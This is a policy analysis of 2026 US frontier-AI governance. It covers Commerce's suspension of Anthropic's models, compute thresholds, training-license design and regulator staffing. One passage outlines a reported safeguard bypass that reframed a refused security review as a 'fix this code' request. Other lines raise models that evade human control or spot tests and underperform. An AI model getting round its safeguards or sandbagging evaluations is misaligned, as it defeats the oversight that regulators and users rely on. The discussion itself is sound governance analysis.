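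*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more favorable to Commerce and called its authority plausible. One argument is that some answers could be controlled technology if they helped a user build a cyberweapon. That would support controlling dangerous answers, but justifying a ban on all access would also require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. After reading the letter, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo, thought it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

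In January, the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled technology over the internet. The House would hardly have needed the bill if BIS clearly had this power. BIS's November rule on rented compute has a stronger legal basis, because it ties the license to chips, which are plainly controlled goods.

Anthropic complied with the order and didn't sue. Thezvi thought it would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but that ECRA would make it hard to get that far and suing would end most hope of a political settlement. Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, did sue, asking a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so little of the order was left to vacate.

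### Speed, criteria and reasons

The government went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Few licensing systems could act that fast, and BIS's usual license review can take 90 days. If Fable really had given ordinary users a cyberweapon, a regulator that had to publish a proposal and wait for comments would have been too slow to help.

But the action was broader than the reported problem, which was a bypass of Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 was already limited to selected organizations, many of which used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the letter stopped that work for two weeks. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards, and the administration refused Britain's request for an exemption.

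Lutnick gave a legal reason but little explanation. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, his letter cited the risk of foreign military-intelligence users deploying the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details and only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. When Lutnick partly lifted the control, he wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but he didn't describe them. Another developer could not learn from these letters what to fix before releasing its own model.

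The technical basis for the restrictions is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the researchers' report, gave a milder account. She said the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the fixes into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

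A bypass shown in a harmless demonstration might also allow something worse, so Thezvi proposed a test. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, see whether the bypass let them exploit it with Fable, and compare the results with GPT-5.5's. This would measure how much the bypass adds to what an attacker could already do, which is what a safety regulator would most need to know. The June 12 letter cited no such test, from CAISI or anyone else.

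The letter also didn't explain what Anthropic would have to show to get the models back, though the company could apply for a license through BIS's ordinary portal. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". Anthropic's only practical appeal was to negotiate with the department that had issued the order.

### The lawmakers' questions

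On June 18, Democratic Reps. Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Reps. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick for the missing criteria. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions. The representatives asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would lead Commerce to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

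The members requested a reply by June 26, the day the controls were partly lifted. No reply has become public. Obernolte and Lieu later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which could supply some of the standards they had asked for.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The test that determines which models it covers is classified. Criteria may now exist, but the public can't check whether officials apply them equally to a company they like and one they are fighting in court.

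### Two readings

One reading is that the security agencies responded well. They heard of a possible danger on Thursday and had removed it by Friday night, using an existing law. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern. Even the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, grants that another government might legitimately have acted similarly.

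The other reading is that this was licensing without standards. The center calls the June actions a "de facto" licensing system, as does the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. OpenAI may have accepted its delay voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. That made it hard to rule out a political motive, especially after the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the action.

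The second reading is stronger, although the government did act quickly. Most of that speed came from the legal instrument, which let a Cabinet secretary impose a binding requirement by letter, without a hearing or a published finding. Congress could give a safety regulator a similar emergency power. The publicly known warning came from a private company, so the episode offers little evidence that the response depended on the security agencies' intelligence, though officials may have had classified information as well. A statute could keep the one-day response and require written reasons within, say, a week, followed by an independent technical review. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

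### The September accord and its task force

The administration next asked companies for safety commitments. These are in a two-page accord that Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. A separate executive order of the same date only changed the official term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

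*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. These measures are voluntary, but the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to put them into law.

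A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but it didn't discuss new laws or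 rules.

On December 3, the companies accepted deadlines for their commitments. Stan reports that, besides hiring auditors, each will form an internal safety-monitoring team and publish a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Each will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31. This last commitment is especially weak because the companies agreed only to aim for it.

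The Force has set no penalty for missing a date. In October, its leaders warned that late reporting and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" but named no consequence. Any real threat comes from outside the accord, since Commerce has shown it can take a model off the market by letter. That power may encourage companies to cooperate, but it is a poor way to enforce an audit deadline. Officials would have to either do nothing or shut down a product, and to justify a shutdown they would need to present a missed audit as an export risk. A regulator that could impose graduated fines could respond more proportionately.

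### What the episode shows about compute

The June restrictions applied to finished models. They were based on a bypass of safeguards on a product already in use, which nobody could have demonstrated before Anthropic trained the model. The stated grounds did not include the size of the training run. Under the June 2 order, a developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered, but the answer depends on the model's cyber ability rather than on compute.

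An is-informed letter would also be a clumsy way to stop a training run. It could bar a developer's foreign employees from accessing the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case of controlled technology. That might cripple a company that depends on foreign researchers and could remove the people best able to fix a safety problem. But the company could continue the run in the United States with American staff, since that exports nothing.

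## Writing the mandate: purpose, threshold and powers over a training run

Congress would need to write at least three clauses to give a safety regulator power over a training run in the United States. One would state the law's purpose, another would set the threshold for which runs or developers it covers, and a third would list what officials may do before, during and after a run. The clauses depend on one another, since a power to stop dangerous training is useless if the dangerous model falls below the threshold.

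### Purpose

ECRA's statement of policy lets the government use export controls only as far as necessary. The main aims are to keep goods from adding significantly to another country's military potential, where that would harm US security, and to advance US foreign policy. Officials following these aims ask who abroad will get an item and what they could do with it. Commerce therefore justified its June letter to Anthropic by citing the risk from foreign military intelligence, not the bypass.

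The safety bills focus on what a model could do, regardless of who holds it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI in both interstate and foreign commerce. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also cite public safety and critical infrastructure, along with national security.

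Under FRONTIER, the regulator then judges a developer's precautions by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could therefore accept a fairly large chance of disaster from a model expected to cure several diseases. If Congress wants to limit the risk regardless of the benefits, it has to write a separate limit into the law.

A purpose clause can also be too narrow or too broad. Under the four senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the licensing evaluation would consider only the four extreme risks, so a model that tended to escape its developer's control could pass if it posed none of those. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would ban certain capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems. Read literally, this ban would outlaw much of today's AI research, because developers already use models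 to write and test the code for new ones.

### What existing law could do about a domestic run

Suppose an American company with an all-American staff and no foreign customers starts a training run in Texas on chips it already owns. Its last model gave testers useful help planning a biological attack, and its engineers expect the new one to be better at this.

ECRA barely applies, because the company exports nothing. BIS also restricts what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programs or military intelligence, and it defines "support" very broadly, but here nobody abroad is receiving support. The company could weaken BIS's position further by releasing the finished model for anyone to download, because export rules generally exempt published software, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If BIS tried to restrict published models, it could face a First Amendment challenge, since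 courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. The institute thinks model weights may be easier to restrict than source code, because people can't read them.

The Defense Production Act covers more domestic activity. Where its powers remain in force, section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which could include information about the run. Past presidents mostly used this section for one-time surveys of an industry, so the legal basis for continuous reporting is less certain. Another part of the act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. In theory, officials could use it to make a company that fails safety conditions work on something else. The institute calls such use unprecedentedly aggressive, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the power to increase production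 rather than prevent it.

Section 708 is more promising if the developers are willing. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The institute suggests that developers could use it to agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs, though the company in Texas could decline to join.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or investigate transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve a foreign country or national. The government could use IEEPA to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. The law would not cover an American company training a model on its own chips unless the government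 found a foreign party with some interest in the transaction.

Together, these laws might let officials find out about the dangerous run, but they give them no reliable way to stop it. A new purpose clause should therefore explicitly cover training, loss of control and harm inside the United States, as well as release and weapons.

### Counting operations

For most current models, a simple formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

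operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter.

Training a model that uses 2 × 10^11 parameters for each token on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, a little under half of the usual 10^26 threshold. The developer could double the data and still stay below it. The formula includes only active parameters, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. If this model had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, an auditor who used that figure would get a result ten times too high.

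A regulator can also estimate a training run's total operations from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer might get 40 percent of that speed. The cluster would then perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It could train the smaller model in two weeks.

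This estimate depends on the utilization rate, which outsiders can't easily observe. At 30 percent, the same 29 days would produce 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50 percent, 1.25 × 10^26. A regulator that knows only the number of chips and the dates would need the developer's logs to tell whether the run crossed the threshold.

The statute must also define which operations count toward the threshold. After the main run, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. FRONTIER includes the computing for reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but it doesn't specify whether this covers generating the attempts or only learning from them, which a short clause could settle. Suppose the model above generates 4 × 10^13 tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The extra training brings the total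 to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Generating the attempts takes another 1.6 × 10^25, which would put the model over it.

### Why a fixed number fails

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

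This is a serious problem for any bill that relies on 10^26 alone. Under FRONTIER, a developer's safety framework must cover each of its frontier models, which the bill defines by the number of operations used in training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be among the best in the world and fall outside the framework, even if the framework covered the developer's larger models. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power would not apply to that model either.

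Critics of compute thresholds have long predicted this, since better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given capability. Lowering the threshold helps, but it also covers more harmless models. The critics seem right to object to fixed thresholds and to using compute alone to decide which models are dangerous. Their objection is weaker against using compute to decide who must notify the regulator, since notifying takes little effort and the threshold can be low. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a regulator has reason to track how much of it a developer has, even when no single training run is very large.

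A finished model often does better on a hard task if it can reason for longer or if many copies work together, but no bill counts the operations this takes toward the size of the training run. If the model above wrote a million tokens to solve one problem, it would use 4 × 10^17 operations, a tiny fraction of its training. A regulator could respond by testing models with as much time and as many copies as a determined user could afford. The regulator should also cover use inside the company, where a developer can devote the most computation to a single task. FRONTIER would require large developers to give the government a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months.

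### Other ways to draw the line

FRONTIER sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI development spending. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill to a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also used revenue to define frontier developers.

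A spending test would catch an efficient developer, because spending includes research and failed experiments as well as the final run. But FRONTIER requires a company to meet both financial tests, and it applies them only to companies that have crossed 10^26 operations. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents and publish information about its models but would not need a safety framework or an annual audit. Requiring a company to meet either financial test instead of both would fix part of this, and applying the spending test regardless of compute would fix the rest.

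A regulator can measure a cluster's size before a training run begins. ControlAI would require a license for any data center or cloud provider above 10^17 operations per second, and a separate license for training runs above 10^25 total operations. The cluster threshold looks far too low. It equals about 100 H100-class chips, which would need almost eight years to complete 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilization. About 3,200 chips could do it in three months, so a threshold near that level would cover such runs while requiring far fewer licenses.

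One advantage of the lower line is that it makes a run harder to split among small sites. Forty sites with 80 chips each would have 3,200 chips in all, yet every site would be below ControlAI's threshold. Splitting the run would slow it down, because chips in distant buildings take longer to exchange data. If utilization fell to 10 percent, the run would take about a year. Better methods could reduce that slowdown, so the training license should apply to the developer's whole run rather than to each site. Cloud companies would also need to identify their customers and add up what related customers rent, or the regulator would probably never learn that the sites were part of the same run.

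**Measured capability** comes closest to what the regulator cares about, and it would cover a dangerous model however little the developer spent on it. But nobody can test a model before training starts. A developer could also train around a known test, and some models might recognize the test and underperform. Capability is therefore better suited to decisions about internal use and release, or to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a run.

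A sensible statute would combine these measures. A developer would have to give notice if it met a spending test or exceeded a fairly low compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations. It would need approval for the largest runs, and for smaller runs that build on a model whose test results indicated danger. A single threshold would be simpler, but it would have missed some of the best models of 2026.

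### Who may move the line

The proposals leave little room to correct the threshold. S.2938 requires a joint resolution of Congress to change it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would create a review office in Commerce, would have the Secretary recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. FRONTIER would let the new Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

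That restriction conflicts with the rest of the provision. The Under Secretary must set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but an Under Secretary who concluded that the right figure was 3 × 10^25 could not adopt it.

One argument for the restriction is that it protects small companies from an ambitious regulator. Congress could give them similar protection by setting a range, say from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold within it. ControlAI would let an expert board set the threshold. The board might know more about the technology, but without a range it could extend licensing to ordinary companies. A range would also partly address the concern that courts will reject such a large delegation, since Congress would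 have approved the lowest figure.

### A training license, step by step

None of the three leading bills of late 2026 appears to require approval for a training run, but several proposals include some of the provisions a training license would have.

| Step | What would happen | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer reports the run before starting it | 2024 senators' framework; ControlAI, through its license application |
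| Approval | The regulator accepts the plan, with conditions, or refuses it | ControlAI |
| Mid-run checks | Inspectors compare the run with the plan and test checkpoints | Partly in FRONTIER's July text, through private assessors |
| Stop order | An official suspends the run | FRONTIER's July text; ControlAI |
| Appeal | The developer contests the order | FRONTIER's July text |

The developer should give the regulator notice of the planned number of operations, the data centers it will use, the start date and the tests it will conduct. FRONTIER bars a large developer from developing a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the developer's names, offices, owners and contacts. A company that doesn't file is fined $10,000 a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the 100,000-chip cluster costs $4.8 million a day to rent, so the fine would add about 0.2 percent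 to that cost.

**Approval.** ControlAI would require a risk management plan, including procedures for shutting down an unacceptably dangerous system. A useful license would turn that plan into conditions, such as a maximum number of operations, security for the weights, and test results that would require the developer to pause. The regulator also needs people who can judge the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement is only as binding as the testing agency's capacity allows. A 30-day review could double the time of a 29-day run, though developers plan large runs well ahead and could apply while still installing chips.

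**Mid-run checks.** An inspector could compare the operations in the logs with the approved total and test a checkpoint each time the logged total doubles. FRONTIER would give IVOs continuing access to the records and systems of very large developers. But an IVO has to report only once every six months, so the 29-day run could begin and end between two reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment if someone had told the office about the run. The SAFE draft could extend its embedded evaluators' work to mid-run checks by giving them an explicit right to test unfinished models.

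**Stop order.** Under FRONTIER, a Secretary who finds an imminent catastrophic risk can suspend development as well as release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and willful ones are crimes. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer, which should include a cloud company that keeps the cluster running. Unlike the June letters, the order must state what the developer has to do to get the restriction lifted.

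The definitions weaken this power. FRONTIER has the same "was trained" wording as S.2938, so a company partway through a large run might escape the order. The bill should cover any run that the developer intends, or the regulator reasonably expects, to cross the threshold. The word "imminent" is another obstacle, because a half-trained model that nobody is using may not pose an immediate threat. A regulator that had approved a training plan could stop the run for a breach of the plan's conditions, without proving that disaster was imminent.

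A pause does limited damage, because the developer can resume from its latest checkpoint and use the chips for other work in the meantime. But the order should specify whether the developer may use existing checkpoints. Otherwise, the developer could end the training and deploy the unfinished model internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act would help at a different stage because it mainly concerns systems that already exist. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The SAFE draft would also almost immediately give the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous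 project but might not hear about it in time.

**Appeal.** Under FRONTIER, the developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force meanwhile unless someone with authority suspends it. That seems right for a real emergency, provided the hearing is quick enough to matter within 45 days. Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage another improvised export letter, although Commerce could still give a different reason or act against a model below the threshold.

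### The burden on new developers

A license could protect today's leading companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams, from smaller competitors. The extent of this protection depends on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on H100-class chips costs about $140 million, and any company that can pay for it can also afford to prepare an application. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a startup or a large university project could afford, but months of waiting for a license could use up much of their funding.

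This is another reason to attach different duties to different thresholds. A startup at 10^25 FLOP could file a short notice and begin at once, unless tests had found an earlier version of its model dangerous. A company planning a run ten times as large would need approval. The startup would still have some compliance costs, and it might delay a promising run to stay below the higher threshold. But exempting every small developer would be a poor solution, because a cheap run can still produce a dangerous model.

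## Staffing and paying for the work

Reviewing training plans, testing unfinished models and inspecting clusters all take skilled staff. BIS has several hundred employees, but most of them license exports, investigate violations or screen foreign technology. CAISI has people who can test models, but very few. A new body would start with no staff and have to compete for recruits with companies that pay several times as much as the government.

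### What BIS has

| Fiscal year | BIS funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $94 million | 403 |
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 |
| 2025 | $191 million | – |
| 2026 | $235 million ($303 million requested) | 830 requested |
| 2027 | $450 million requested | 1,077 requested |

BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that screens foreign technology in US supply chains. The unit that handles licensing grew from 217 positions to 218, while the number of license applications BIS processed rose 53 percent, to 37,943 in 2023. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant. GAO also found BIS had done no bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016.

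The Bureau of Industry and Security's funding stayed flat in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) reports that each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. Congress provided about $68 million less than the bureau requested.

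BIS wants 290 more enforcement agents for 2027, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* includes the full $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $414.2 million. Neither was law in early December. Congress had passed a stopgap bill to keep the government running through December 11, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*.

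Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that the budget request would raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The licensing side would get 38 specialized engineers and technical experts to assess goods and support enforcement cases, but their described duties do not include testing AI models.

BIS has also become slower at processing applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in calendar 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), compared this with 38 days in 2023 and pointed out that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before those losses. The 20 percent figure covers the whole department,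 and Warren's letter asked how many people had left BIS itself.

Exporters of advanced technology report longer waits than BIS's average. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put the average wait for licenses to export chips to allies at 76 days in early 2025. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and the ones with the worst delays had the most reason to reply. Still, BIS's average covers only applications it has finished processing, so an application pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it.

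### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that may have helped Chinese customers get around US chip controls. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate. He called Megaspeed a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government and said this was another case of chips reaching China through shell companies (Cotton, 2025).

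Much less is established. Singapore's police confirmed to Reuters that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law (Cherney). The evidence for a US investigation comes from anonymous sources because the inquiry isn't public (*Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties*, 2025). No charges against the company are publicly known. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, has since mapped the ownership of a "$4.6B chip importer already under U.S. scrutiny", apparently Megaspeed.

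Even if the Times was right about the remote customers, the arrangement may have been legal at the time, because BIS's rule on renting chips to Chinese companies dates only from November 2026. The case therefore raises questions about BIS's legal powers as well as its staffing.

The staffing was thin. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). In fiscal 2025, it completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users in 73 countries, and officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them. With 12 officers, that is about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. In July 2026, Kessler said there were 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65.

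More officers would help BIS check whether the chips were still in Malaysia. But finding out who was renting them would take customer records, usage logs and someone who can interpret them, which is closer to a safety regulator's work than to a customs inspection.

BIS can build a large case when goods physically cross borders. It helped lead the investigation behind the March 2026 indictment of three people accused of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to China through Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Supermicro cofounder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors haven't charged the company. If the charges are true, the scheme grew very large before anyone stopped it. An inspector general's report, summarized by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, similarly found that licensing officers had handled applications adequately but that BIS hadn't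 minimized the risk of unauthorized releases of technology to China.

### What CAISI has

CAISI's work is closer to what a training license requires, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the center as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its director resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had taken over temporarily. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which would be a large loss of experience for such a small office. Reuters uses the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence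 (CAISSI).

The center began as the AI Safety Institute, which could receive up to $10 million under the fiscal 2024 spending agreement. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would authorize $100 million a year and move the center out of NIST (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). That month, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

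An authorization only allows Congress to provide the money later. The House spending bill for 2027 would cut NIST's funding by 29.6 percent, to $1.3 billion, so the center could gain a larger legal mandate while NIST, its parent agency, is laying people off.

### Hiring against the AI companies

The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. A senior researcher at a frontier company can earn several times that, much of it in stock. A safety regulator could recruit in three ways, and each creates its own conflicts of interest.

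Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and it could let an AI safety regulator do the same. The regulator's salaries still wouldn't match the companies', but the smaller pay cut could attract people who want to do public work. Some would later return to industry. A two-year ban on joining a frontier developer after leaving the regulator would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but with only about six such developers, it would also rule out much of the job market. Applicants would want higher pay in return, or a salary during the ban.

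Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for two years, with a possible extension of two more. They can't borrow staff from AI companies this way, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but also excludes most people who have trained a frontier model. An academic on loan may still depend on a developer for research funding or free computing, and leaves the agency just as their experience becomes most useful.

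Contractors can start quickly and charge market rates. But few firms can test a frontier model, and most of them also want work from the developers. When the contract ends, the regulator loses access to much of what the contractor learned.

Employees who come from industry may hold shares in a private AI company that they can't sell, and they would have to stay out of decisions that affect the value of those shares. That could include decisions about the company's rivals, which would leave them with little to do. A sensible regulator would use special pay for the people who make recommendations, borrow academics to design tests, and hire contractors mainly for software and secure computing. It would also need to start early because, as Bullock argues, the government can't build this expertise in a few months.

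### How many people the work would take

Suppose six frontier developers each start two training runs a year that need approval and release four models that need a full review. Reviewing a training plan and then checking the run takes 22 person-weeks. Testing a model before release takes 40 person-weeks, or ten people for four weeks. Three evaluators work full time inside each company. A reviewer does 40 weeks of review work a year, and every reviewer or evaluator needs one colleague to build tests, handle legal work, run secure systems or manage.

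The reviews would take 6 × (2 × 22 + 4 × 40) = 1,224 person-weeks, or about 31 people. Adding the 18 evaluators inside companies makes 49, and support staff bring the total to about 97. BIS's 2024 budget was about $326,000 per position. At that rate, this staff would cost around $32 million a year, not counting any special pay or computing for the tests.

All these inputs are guesses, but some matter much more than others. The table changes one at a time.

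| Assumption | Base | Range tried | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 5 to 8 | 81 to 130 |
| Training runs per developer | 2 | 1 to 4 | 91 to 110 |
| Full release reviews per developer | 4 | 2 to 12 | 73 to 193 |
| Person-weeks per release review | 40 | 15 to 100 | 67 to 169 |
| Evaluators inside each company | 3 | 0 to 6 | 61 to 133 |
| Support staff per reviewer or evaluator | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 73 to 146 |

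Staffing and cost depend most on how many releases need a full review, and next on the depth of each review. Developers update their models often, so a statute that treated every substantial update as a new release could double the staff. AI tools might automate much of the testing, though somebody would have to check the results. The two factors multiply. At 12 releases per developer and 100 person-weeks per review, the regulator would need about 410 people and $133 million. Congress could control much of this cost by defining which updates need only a short comparison with the previous version.

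Staffing for the average workload could also leave companies waiting for reviews. The base estimate includes 24 people for release reviews, enough for two teams of ten. If four companies finished models in the same month, two would wait about a month for a team. Such clustering is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI scheduled public releases 17 days apart in June 2026.

Chip licensing would add a lot of work. BIS processed about 140 applications in 2025 for each position its licensing unit had the year before, and that unit also has other duties. At that rate, if 2,000 applications a year concerned advanced chips and each took four times the average effort, the work would require another 57 people, not counting anyone who inspects buildings abroad.

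### Who pays

**Annual appropriations** keep Congress in charge but make planning hard. BIS officials told GAO that volatile funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual request. A stopgap bill normally continues last year's funding, which is particularly bad for a new agency that had little or none. A hostile Congress could also leave a regulator's powers intact but not fund the staff who use them.

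**Industry fees** are more stable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews since 1992, and in return the agency commits to target review times, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. If six AI developers split $32 million equally, each would pay about $5.3 million, or roughly 0.16 percent of annual AI spending for a company that just meets FRONTIER's spending test for very large developers.

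Funding an AI regulator through fees is difficult because so few companies would pay them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can spread its costs over more than 90 power reactors, while an AI regulator could lose a sixth of its income if one developer failed or merged with another. If it charged for each review, it would also lose money by stopping a company's work. An annual levy based on development spending would avoid the second problem, provided companies owed it regardless of the regulator's decisions. Congress should set the formula in the statute so that companies can't bargain over review times when the fees come up for renewal.

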